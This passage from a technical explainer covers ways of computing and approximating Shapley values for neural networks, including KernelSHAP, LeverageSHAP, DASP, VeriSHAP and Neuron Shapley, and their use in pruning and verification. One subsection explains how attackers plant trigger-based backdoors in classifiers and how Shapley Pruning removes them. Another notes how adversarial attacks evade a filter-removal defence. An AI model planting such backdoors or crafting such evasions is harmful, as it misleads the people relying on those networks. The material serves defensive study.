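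An error of 0.05 can still produce a false ranking. Feature 3 adds 0.5 in every order, so its estimate is always exact. In each order, whichever of features 1 and 2 arrives later gets a credit of 1, and the other gets none. If the estimate for feature 1 is 0.55, the estimate for feature 2 must be 0.45, so the estimates rank feature 1 above feature 3 and feature 3 above feature 2, although all three true values are equal. With 100 sampled orders, the chance that the estimates correctly show a tie is only about 8%.

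The spread of the recorded contributions normally indicates the size of the error, but it can mislead when large contributions are rare. For example, a model might multiply 20 features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Each feature adds 1 if it arrives last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.05. In ten random orders, a given feature has a 60% chance of never arriving last, in which case its estimate and apparent standard error are both 0.

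Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, used sampling to obtain reference values for networks too large for exact calculation. For a network that classified 200-letter DNA sequences, they ran about 800,000 iterations on each of 50 sequences before accepting the result as converged. That is feasible for testing other methods, but slow for someone who needs an explanation with every prediction.

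### Fitting the scores by regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, treats Shapley values as the answer to a fitting problem. It looks for scores $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ such that the scores of a coalition's members add up, as nearly as possible, to what the coalition earns. The scores must add up exactly for the full group. Subject to that constraint, they minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\left[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\right]\right)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

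With these weights, and with every coalition in the sum, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. In the small network every weight is $1/6$, so all six partial coalitions count equally. The constraint is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3=1.5$. Substituting it into the sum and leaving out the common weight gives

$$\phi_1^2+(1-\phi_1)^2+\phi_2^2+(1-\phi_2)^2+2(\phi_3-0.5)^2,$$

which is smallest when all three scores are 0.5. The fit is not perfect. Feature 1 alone earns 0, for instance, but has a score of 0.5. No set of individual scores can reproduce a payoff that two features earn only together, but the best compromise is the Shapley value.

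KernelSHAP saves time by fitting only a sample of coalitions. Every payoff it computes helps to estimate all $n$ scores. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to $w(|S|)$, which favours very small and very large ones. With 64 features, it draws single-feature coalitions about 16 times as often as 32-feature coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this choice of probabilities is a rule of thumb.

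Practical versions avoid drawing the same coalition twice, and whenever they draw a coalition they also draw its complement, the features left out. The small network shows why pairing can help. If one samples orders and follows each with its reverse, feature 2 comes before feature 1 in one of the two, so the average for feature 1 is always exactly 0.5. When more than two features interact, pairing does not always remove the sampling error completely.

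Musco and Witter replace the rule of thumb with leverage scores, which measure how much each data point matters to a regression. Computing these scores normally requires processing all $2^n-2$ partial coalitions, but Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of size $s$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. When it fits the regression, it divides each coalition's weight by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling.

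This choice comes with a guarantee. With on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)+n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ payoffs, the estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|_2^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|_2^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best individual scores fit the coalition payoffs. It is 0 if features never interact, and large if most of the payoff comes from combinations. The guarantee is thus weakest for strongly non-linear models, and Musco and Witter found that the actual errors of all the regression methods also grew with $\gamma$. Calculating $\gamma$ requires the true Shapley values and the payoffs of all coalitions, so the theorem does not provide an error bar for a particular prediction.

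Musco and Witter tested LeverageSHAP on eight datasets, using tree models because another algorithm can quickly compute exact marginal values for them. LeverageSHAP roughly halved the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard software. On Communities, the dataset with the largest errors, the mean relative squared error with $10n$ payoffs was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Much of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP therefore came from the earlier refinements. In separate tests of each component, pairing alone cut LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of about four or more. Musco and Witter note that later work by Chen and colleagues proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

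### Passing averages through the layers

Sampling and regression need only the network's outputs, but Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a method by Ancona and colleagues, also uses its internal structure. A Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so for each size $k$, DASP estimates the average output over random coalitions of that size, once with feature $i$ and once without it. The feature's score is the average of the differences over all sizes.

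DASP avoids sampling coalitions by approximating the distribution of each unit's value over random coalitions. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is random because the coalition is random. DASP computes the sum's mean and variance, treats the sum as normally distributed, and passes the mean and variance through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns a mean $\mu$ into $W\mu+b$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ into $W^2\sigma^2$, where $W^2$ is $W$ with each entry squared. Known formulas give the mean and variance after a ReLU, and DASP again treats the result as normal. It ignores correlations between units in the same layer.

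In the small network, DASP's errors enter at the ReLU. Suppose that one feature other than feature 1 is present. Without feature 1, the input to the ReLU is −1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average after the ReLU is 0. DASP replaces these two possibilities with a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Part of that curve lies above zero, so the estimated average is 0.042. With feature 1, the correct average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.542. The two errors cancel, so the difference between the estimates is exactly 0.5, but errors in a deep network need not cancel.

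DASP needs about $n^2$ evaluations, or fewer if it skips some coalition sizes. Ancona and colleagues tested it on a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, where they could compute exact Shapley values by running the network 262,144 times for each of 100 patient records. DASP was closer to the exact values than the faster methods that work backwards through the network. Sampling became more accurate than DASP only after many more evaluations, even with each DASP evaluation counted as two. Results on the DNA sequences and on handwritten digits were similar, and on the digits KernelSHAP did worse than simple sampling.

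Sampling keeps getting more accurate with more computation, but DASP's approximation error remains even after it has evaluated every coalition size. DASP is therefore useful for quick explanations and unsuitable as a reference.

### Bounding many coalitions at once

Verified SHAP (VeriSHAP), a 2026 method by Boetius and colleagues, computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain the Shapley value. The interval shrinks as the computation continues, eventually to the exact value. The method relies on bound propagation, which verifiers use to prove that a network's answer cannot change within a region of inputs.

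Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, layer by layer. In its simplest form, each number in the network has an interval. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and every input lies between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its lower limit is

$$\max(0,W)\,\underline{x}+\min(0,W)\,\overline{x}+b,$$

where the maximum and minimum apply to each weight separately. Positive weights take the lowest inputs and negative weights the highest. Swapping $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ gives the upper limit. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0.

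Coalitions are sets, though, while bound propagation needs ranges of numbers. VeriSHAP therefore represents each coalition as a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each feature absent. The network receives

$$m*x+(1-m)*z,$$

where $z$ is the baseline and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. For the marginal value function, VeriSHAP does this for each row of a background dataset and averages the bounds. It also lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.3 is a blend of the actual and baseline values that no coalition ever produces, but limits that hold for all blends also hold for all coalitions. The extra blends can make the limits wider than necessary. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that this effect was tiny compared with the looseness of bound propagation itself.

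For feature 1 of the small network, with the all-zero baseline, the marginal contribution in terms of the other two mask entries is

$$\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(m_2)+0.5m_3\right]-\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(m_2-1)+0.5m_3\right].$$

With simple intervals, the first bracket lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct but needlessly wide, because they allow feature 3 to be present in one bracket and absent from the other, when it is always either present in both or absent from both.

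Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs, so shared terms can cancel. Here $m_2$ is never negative and $m_2-1$ is never positive, so the first ReLU equals $m_2$ and the second equals 0. The terms with $m_3$ cancel, leaving a contribution of $m_2$, which has bounds 0 and 1. When the input to a ReLU could have either sign, the method must enclose the ReLU's graph between two straight lines, and the gap between them widens the final bounds.

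### Splitting coalitions into branches

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the Shapley value of feature 1 also lies between 0 and 1. To narrow this interval, VeriSHAP divides the coalitions into groups, called branches, and bounds each group separately.

A branch has a set of included features and a set of excluded features. It contains every coalition that has all the included features and none of the excluded ones, with the other features free to be present or absent. VeriSHAP splits a branch by picking a free feature and making two new branches, one that includes it and one that excludes it. The branches never overlap, and together they cover all the coalitions that feature $i$ could join.

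VeriSHAP also needs the total Shapley weight of a branch without listing its coalitions. Let $r$ be the number of included features and $s$ the number of included and excluded features together. The weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Boetius and colleagues prove this with an integral, but it also follows from random orders. Consider only feature $i$ and the $s$ features whose status the branch fixes. Feature $i$ is equally likely to take any of the $s+1$ places among them, so exactly $r$ come before it with probability $1/(s+1)$. Those $r$ features are equally likely to be any of $\binom{s}{r}$ sets, only one of which is the set the branch includes. The branch's weight is therefore $1/\left((s+1)\binom{s}{r}\right)$. For example, a branch that includes two features and excludes one has weight $1/(4\times3)=1/12$. The weight does not depend on the total number of features,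 so the first split always gives each half a weight of $1/2$, even if each half contains $2^{62}$ coalitions.

If $\underline\Delta_B$ and $\overline\Delta_B$ are the lower and upper bounds on the contribution of feature $i$ within branch $B$, then

$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B.$$

Splitting on feature 2 settles the question for feature 1:

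| Branch | $s$ | $r$ | Weight | Bounds on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before splitting: all coalitions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After splitting: feature 2 included | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| After splitting: feature 2 excluded | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 0 |

After the split, both the lower and the upper bound equal $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=0.5$, the exact Shapley value. The status of feature 3 makes no difference, so there is no need to split on it. With simple intervals, the bounds after this split would still be 0 and 1, and feature 3 would need splitting too.

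VeriSHAP eventually reaches the exact value if it keeps splitting, because every branch ends up with a single coalition, for which bound propagation returns the exact contribution. This can take up to $2^{n-1}$ branches for one feature, so the worst case is still exponential. VeriSHAP saves time only when a branch's bounds meet early, as they did for feature 1. It then adds the branch's contribution to a running total and discards the branch.

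Boetius and colleagues prove that a linear model needs no splitting. Their further claim, that the method stops as soon as the contribution is linear within every branch, is too strong. In the small network, the contribution of feature 1 is $m_2$, which is linear before any split, yet the first bounds are 0 and 1. The proof for linear models works because a feature's contribution in such a model is constant.

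VeriSHAP's speed depends strongly on which branches it splits and which features it splits them on. The standard version splits the branches whose weight times the gap between their bounds is largest, since those contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. Within a branch, it splits on the feature to which the contribution could be most sensitive. It also computes all the Shapley values together by bounding the payoff $v(S)$ instead of each feature's contribution, so one set of branches works for every feature.

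Tighter bounds are not always worth the extra computing time. In a test on one record from the Sonar dataset, simple intervals left an uncertainty of ±29% of the network's output after 400 seconds. CROWN-IBP, which combines simple intervals with linear bounds, reduced this to ±1.13%. A third method had tighter bounds for each branch but processed fewer branches in the same time, and reached only ±1.37%.

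### Results on images and tables

Boetius and colleagues divided a single image of a handwritten 2 into an 8-by-8 grid of superpixels and measured how much each one contributed to a small convolutional network's score for the digit 4. With an all-zero baseline and one graphics processor, VeriSHAP computed the exact Shapley values of all 64 superpixels in 34 seconds. After 25 seconds, its bounds were already tight enough to show the overall pattern.

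VeriSHAP ran 512 rounds of up to 4,096 splits each, about two million at most, rather than examining $2^{64}$ coalitions one by one. Boetius and colleagues explain that bound propagation found the value function to be constant across many coalitions, so VeriSHAP could resolve large groups of them at once. The black baseline probably helped, because the background around each digit in this dataset is also black, and adding a completely black superpixel leaves the input unchanged. This result comes from one image with many inactive players, so it is weak evidence that other images would be equally easy.

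Boetius and colleagues also used tabular datasets to compare VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a program that enumerates all coalitions. For each dataset they trained a network and explained its output for ten test records, using the marginal value function with 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that the true value differs from the midpoint of the interval by at most 10% of the network's output, and a dash means that the program ran out of time or memory.

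| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
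| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration is faster on the two smallest tables and runs out of memory on the rest. A program could avoid the memory problem by enumerating coalitions in batches and keeping only running totals, so the comparison may exaggerate VeriSHAP's advantage for exact values. If running time grows in proportion to the number of coalitions, the 9 seconds for German become about five minutes for 25 features, which is close to VeriSHAP's time on Auto, although the networks differ. For 60 features, the same calculation gives about 300,000 years, so enumeration is not a practical alternative to the bounds on Sonar.

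Those bounds are still rather loose. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would receive less than 2% of it, so an interval that extends 10% in each direction would be too wide to determine the sign of most features' Shapley values. Such bounds can identify a few dominant features. To prove that one feature has a higher Shapley value than another, their intervals must not overlap.

VeriSHAP produced no tight bounds on three other datasets, HepatitisC, LungCancer and Online News. These have 28, 56 and 58 features, all fewer than Sonar, and the HepatitisC network had only two hidden layers of eight units, so the number of features is a poor guide to difficulty. The width of the first bounds is a better guide. Its correlation with the number of branches needed to get within 10% was 0.956 on a logarithmic scale, so a user can often tell early that VeriSHAP won't produce tight bounds.

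Boetius and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 32,768 hidden units on Mushroom and found that the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the running time depends on the complexity of the function a network computes, and large and small networks probably compute similar functions on this easy dataset. The shape of the activation function had a large effect. Computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network with eight hidden units and 670 seconds when the units used tanh, a smooth curve with no straight pieces.

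Boetius and colleagues also compare VeriSHAP's running time with that of estimators. A single KernelSHAP run doesn't show how accurate its estimates are, so they repeated it 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. With the largest sample that fitted in memory, the 100 runs took 346 seconds on Mushroom, where VeriSHAP computed exact values in 25 seconds, and 351 seconds on Auto, where VeriSHAP took 316. On Default they took 123 seconds, slightly less than VeriSHAP's 133. But 100 repetitions is a demanding standard. Sampling orders gives a standard error from one run, which is enough for many purposes.

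VeriSHAP may be most useful for testing other methods. Earlier comparisons mostly used tree models or very small networks, because exact values were not available for anything else. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks too, when measured against VeriSHAP's values with the average input as the baseline. TreeMSR, a newer estimator that Witter and colleagues had tested on tree models, did well on some datasets and badly on others.

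A proven Shapley value is correct only for the value function used in the proof. VeriSHAP could prove the score that feature 3 of the small network receives under either baseline, and both proofs would be valid. Boetius and colleagues say they do not aim to defend SHAP's axioms. Their method removes the error in computing a score, but the score may still be unsuited to the question being asked.

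## Measuring the contribution of neurons

The players in a coalition game can also be parts of the network. The input stays complete, and a coalition is the set of neurons left on while the others are switched off. The payoff is usually accuracy or loss over a whole dataset, so a neuron's Shapley value measures its contribution to the network's overall performance rather than to a single prediction. The players may be single neurons, the filters of an image classifier (each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image), or the attention heads of a language model, which carry information between words in the text.

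### Knocking out several units at once

The idea of measuring a neuron's contribution came from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does by disabling it and observing what fails. This can mislead them if another region takes over. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) therefore introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which disables elements in many combinations. The payoff $v(S)$ is the system's performance when the elements in $S$ are intact and all others are disabled. The paper applied MSA to a model of the neurons that control a lamprey's swimming, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling.

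Biologists can rarely test every combination of neurons. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed experiments in which researchers had used a laser to destroy sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 combinations, but the researchers had tested only 31. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a regression model to the results, used it to predict the missing payoffs, and computed Shapley values from the completed table. The ASE pair had the highest Shapley value for every chemical that attracted the worms. The ASH pair had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found the chemical more often without it. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

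Most of those payoffs were predictions, and the model explained only 65–80% of the variation in results it wasn't trained on. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel in the average if the model is unbiased. A systematic error, such as overestimating the performance of badly damaged worms, would not cancel.

Artificial networks allow far more experiments. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, in which it averaged 337 points against 148 for random play. When they removed neurons one at a time, losing neuron 0 made little difference, but MSA, with 1,000 random orders, ranked it highest. Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, although removing the whole neuron, with that connection and ten others, did almost none.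 The neuron inhibits itself through this connection, so without it the neuron probably keeps sending a harmful signal, which stops if the whole neuron is removed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results, which is fair if the aim is to divide credit among neurons that can replace one another. But the single removal correctly showed that the intact network can do without neuron 0, and someone who wants to delete just one neuron needs that result rather than the Shapley value.

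### What an absent neuron outputs

A disabled neuron must still pass some number to the next layer. Zero is a simple choice, but the neuron may never normally produce it. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) instead fixes a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. This removes the filter's information about the particular image while keeping the average signal unchanged.

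The value used to replace a neuron's output matters in the same way as the baseline for an input feature. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every input. Replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. Replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on, which can ruin the network's accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou do not retrain the network after disabling filters, because even brief retraining for each coalition would take too much computation. Their scores therefore measure the damage to the network before any retraining to compensate. They also reject treating one layer's neurons as input features and applying an ordinary feature-scoring method, because this leaves out interactions with neurons in other layers.

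### Finding the top filters among thousands

The largest test in "Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" used Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. The payoff was accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. For each random ordering of the filters, the algorithm starts with the full network, removes the filters one by one in that order, and records how much accuracy falls at each step.

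Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3. The algorithm therefore stops removing filters once accuracy drops below a threshold, and records a contribution of zero for each remaining filter. This truncation avoids roughly nine-tenths of the computation. (Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20% accuracy in one place and 10% in another.)

Because the Shapley value counts all coalition sizes equally, about 90% of the weight in each filter's average falls on networks too damaged to work, where the filter contributes almost nothing. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on what a filter adds when at least nine-tenths of the others are present. The scores are also tiny, averaging about 0.00004 per filter, because by efficiency they add up to the network's accuracy of about 74%, minus the negligible accuracy of a network with no working filters.

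A further saving comes from treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only the 100 highest-scoring filters, and did not need precise values for the rest. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and compares it with the current 100th-highest estimate. If the interval lies clearly above or below that number, the filter gets no more samples. After $t$ recorded contributions with variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the interval extends in each direction by

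$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit procedure needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling did, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than that agreement suggests. Ghorbani and Zou ran about 3,000 orders on Inception-v3 with $\delta=0.1$, so the last term of the formula alone is at least 0.0023, more than 50 times the average filter's score. The intervals can separate a few outstanding filters from the rest, but they cannot rank the rest. Even with these savings in computation, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

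### What happened when filters were removed

Ghorbani and Zou computed separate scores for three payoffs and then removed the filters that each set of scores pointed to.

| Payoff | Filters removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Inception-v3 | Top 10 | Accuracy | 74% | 38% |
| Accuracy of Inception-v3 | Top 20 | Accuracy | 74% | 8% |
| Attack success minus accuracy, Inception-v3 | Top 16 | Attack success | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
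| | | Accuracy on clean images | 74% | 67% |
| Accuracy of SqueezeNet on a balanced set of faces | Most negative | Accuracy for Black women | 54.7% | 81.9% |
| | | Average accuracy | 84.9% | 91.7% |

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to chance, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged, so the scores did identify filters the network depends on. Ranking filters by neuron conductance, a rival method based on gradients, required removing about twice as many to produce the same drop.

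Scores for a single class worked similarly, and the payoff was the share of that class's images that the network recognised. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" cut this share to 8%, compared with 40% for filters ranked by neuron conductance. But Ghorbani and Zou tested each class on only 25 images, so each image accounts for four percentage points.

The adversarial test used an attack that changed every pixel by up to 16/255 to push each image into a randomly chosen class. Because Shapley values are additive, a filter's score in this test is its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to accuracy. A filter can therefore score highly because it helps the attacker or because it does little for clean images. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the attack relied on rather different filters.

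The fall in attack success to 0.1% applies only to the original attack. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack that works. Attacks built on other networks, without knowledge of this one, became 37% less successful on average. These results are evidence about particular attacks and give no lower bound on any image's maximum safe radius.

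The SqueezeNet test used a classifier that predicted gender from faces and was least accurate on Black women. The filters removed were those with the most negative scores, which lowered accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Removing them raised accuracy for both Black and white women and lowered it only slightly on the original test data. Choosing filters by neuron conductance meant removing 105, many more than with Neuron Shapley, and raised average accuracy only to 88.7%. The payoff was average accuracy rather than the gap between groups. It identified the right filters because most of the errors were on women, but in another classifier a filter could raise the average while widening the gap.

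### Pruning and planted backdoors

Pruning deletes low-scoring units to make a network smaller, ideally without much loss of accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou credit Stier and colleagues with trying this on fairly small networks in 2018. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Stier, 2024) treats Shapley-based pruning as one method of neural architecture search, the automatic design of a network's structure.

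Duplicate neurons make pruning risky. In the glove game, both right gloves have low Shapley values, but deleting both reduces the payoff to zero. Once one is deleted, the other's Shapley value rises to 1/2. A pruning method that deletes neurons in batches therefore needs to recompute the values between batches, or at least test the smaller network.

Ghorbani and Zou examined such redundancy with a second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout, which randomly disables filters during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Its filters' scores were closer to zero than the first network's. It kept working after almost half its filters were removed, lowest-scoring first, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined its performance. This network could therefore spare its low-scoring filters together, though the glove game shows that low scores don't guarantee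 this.

Pruning can also target backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a network during training, for example by adding a small patch to some training images and giving them a false label. The network works normally unless an input contains the patch, called the trigger. Guan and colleagues proposed Shapley Pruning to find and remove the neurons responsible. As Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, the payoff is the success rate of the backdoor attack, so the method deletes the highest-scoring neurons. Measuring that rate requires the trigger or a reconstruction of it. A low rate after pruning shows that this trigger now rarely works, but another backdoor could remain.

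### Components of language models

Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended these games to language models, whose output is more than a single number. *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit et al., 2025) presents a version of MSA that gives each unit a separate contribution to every pixel, word fragment or class score in the output. The paper applies it to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Scoring every output separately takes few extra runs, because running a damaged network once produces all its outputs.

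The number of players is a greater obstacle. TinyLlama, a small language model, has 704 attention heads (32 in each of 22 layers). *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation to score the heads on 500 school mathematics problems. The highest scores clustered in layers 8 to 16.

An approximation of this kind keeps the effects of single heads and of pairs and drops those of larger groups. If $a_i$ is the effect of head $i$ alone and $a_{ij}$ is what heads $i$ and $j$ add as a pair, the equal-shares rule from the uniqueness proof gives

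$$\phi_i\approx a_i+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}a_{ij}.$$

This requires evaluating 247,456 pairs instead of $2^{704}$ coalitions. But suppose three heads can each do the same job, and the payoff is 1 if at least one is present. Each head alone has an effect of 1 and each pair has a correction of −1, so the formula gives every head a score of 0, although each head's exact Shapley value is 1/3. An approximation built from the smallest coalitions can therefore miss a group of interchangeable heads completely.

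A smaller game avoids the problem. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of one attention head among its three channels, the query, key and value. The query and key determine which words the head reads from, and the value determines what it passes on. A present channel uses its activations from the original prompt, and an absent one uses those from a contrasting prompt. With only three players, one can compute the Shapley values exactly. They add up to the change in the head's importance between the two prompts, so the contrasting prompt serves as the baseline.

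SHAP values for attention heads can be computed without disabling any heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict from a language model's attention patterns whether the model's output is correct, and computes SHAP values for that classifier. These values show which heads help the classifier detect errors, but not which heads cause them. The paper then tests for causes by zeroing up to 800 heads in the language model itself and comparing the effect with that of zeroing random heads.

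### Neuron scores in testing

Jin and colleagues built DeepSensor, a program that uses neuron scores to search for inputs a network gets wrong. The payoff is the change in the network's loss when a small perturbation is added to an image. The program labels a neuron "excitable" if its score is above 0.5, then adjusts the perturbation to make as many neurons excitable as possible.

DeepSensor was compared with three earlier testing programs on seven image classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified images for each. It found only 0.1% to 4% more errors than the best rival, but the errors covered 15% to 31% more wrong classes. The advantage was much larger on networks deliberately trained on mislabelled images with patches added. In one such network for handwritten digits, 1,000 test inputs from DeepSensor produced 757 errors, compared with 204 for the best rival.

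It is less clear whether DeepSensor's results are due to Shapley values. In one example, it classifies 37% of a network's 12,426 neurons as excitable. These roughly 4,600 neurons each have a score above 0.5, so their scores add up to more than 2,300. By the efficiency property, the scores of all neurons should add up to the change in loss, but a rise of only 10 means that the probability of the right class has fallen by a factor of 22,000. Unless the other neurons have very large negative scores, DeepSensor's scores are either rescaled or poor approximations of Shapley values.

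Jin and colleagues also report that retraining on DeepSensor's inputs makes a network's robustness bound about three times larger. They measure the bound with CLEVER, which samples points near an input and uses the steepest slope it finds as a Lipschitz constant. Because the slope may be steeper somewhere between the samples, CLEVER can overestimate the safe radius, so its estimates don't prove the improvement.

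### Why a proof for a pruned network may not transfer

Many verifiers tighten their bounds by splitting on a ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative and handling the two cases separately. A verifier could use neuron scores to choose which neuron to split on, but an accuracy-based Shapley value may be a poor guide. In the small network from earlier, the ReLU neuron provides 1 of the 1.5 units of output at $(1,1,1)$, but if no feature changes by more than 0.2, its input stays positive and splitting on it doesn't tighten the bounds. Near $(0.5,0.5,1)$, the neuron outputs little or nothing, but its input can have either sign, so a split may help. A better score for this purpose would use the tightness of the verifier's bounds as the payoff.

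Pruning before verification is also tempting, since a smaller network is usually easier to analyse. The difficulty is that accuracy on a dataset says nothing about the inputs between the data points. Suppose a network's margin between the right class and its only rival is

$$g(x)=0.8-20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.85),$$

and $x_1$ never exceeds 0.85 in the dataset. The ReLU neuron is then silent on all the data, and its Shapley value for accuracy is zero. Pruning it leaves a constant margin of 0.8, and a verifier can easily prove that the pruned network never changes its answer. But for an input with $x_1=0.7$, the original network has an adversarial example only 0.2 away. At $x_1=0.9$, its margin is −0.2.

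The proof carries over to the original network if there is a small enough bound on the difference between the two networks' margins. Let $h$ be the pruned network's margin, and suppose that $|g(x')-h(x')|\le\eta$ for every input $x'$ in the region. If $h(x')$ is greater than $\eta$ throughout the region, then $g(x')$ is positive there, and the original network always gives the same answer. In the example, $\eta$ is 1 for changes of up to 0.2, so the condition fails because the pruned network's margin is only 0.8. For changes of up to 0.18, $\eta$ is 0.6, so the proof holds for the original network too. With several rival classes, the condition must hold for each one.

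Bound propagation can compute $\eta$ by treating the two networks as one larger network that outputs the difference between their margins. This calculation includes the original network, so pruning saves work only if the difference is easier to bound than the original margin. Someone who deploys the pruned network can skip this step, because the proof already applies to that network. Adversarial examples found on the pruned network are simpler to transfer, since running the original network once on each example shows whether it misclassifies that example too.

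## Setting up a verification game over input features

Contribution scores can also help a verifier decide which parts of an input to change together. Even a small greyscale image has hundreds of pixels, and an adversary could alter them in too many combinations to test one by one. A verification game breaks the search into turns, in which Player I picks a feature and Player II can change only that feature. The verifier must first divide the input into features, for example by scoring each dimension by its effect on the output and grouping dimensions with similar scores.

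Wu and colleagues built such a game and DeepGame, a tool to solve it. Some of the same researchers had already published a simpler game, which explains several of DeepGame's rules.

### An earlier game with a helper, an opponent or chance

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents a game for testing image classifiers using only their outputs. The game starts from the original image. On each turn, Player I picks a feature, then Player II picks a set of pixels and either raises or lowers all their values by a fixed amount $\tau$. The next turn starts from the altered image. A state of the game is therefore an image, together with the chosen feature if Player II is about to move.

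Play stops when the image reaches a chosen wrong class or when its distance from the original exceeds a limit $d$. In either case the reward is 1 divided by the final distance, so a closer adversarial example earns more. A play that ends outside the limit earns less than $1/d$, and therefore less than any play that finds an adversarial example within the limit.

Player I always tries to maximize the reward. Player II can help, oppose, or choose at random, a role Wicker and colleagues call "nature". With perfect play, the distance is shortest if Player II helps and longest if Player II opposes.

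If Player II moves at random, Player I maximises the average reward, which is different from minimising the average distance. Suppose one choice leads to distances of 1 and 9 with equal chance, and another always leads to a distance of 2. The first has an average reward of 0.56 and the second has 0.5, so Player I prefers the first, although its average distance is 5 rather than 2.

The opposing role is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because an opponent who controls the pixels can waste moves, for example by raising a pixel on one turn and lowering it on the next forever. Such a play never meets a stopping condition, although Wicker and colleagues assume that every play eventually does. Their experiments used a helpful Player II, who gains nothing by stalling.

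### Finding features without the network

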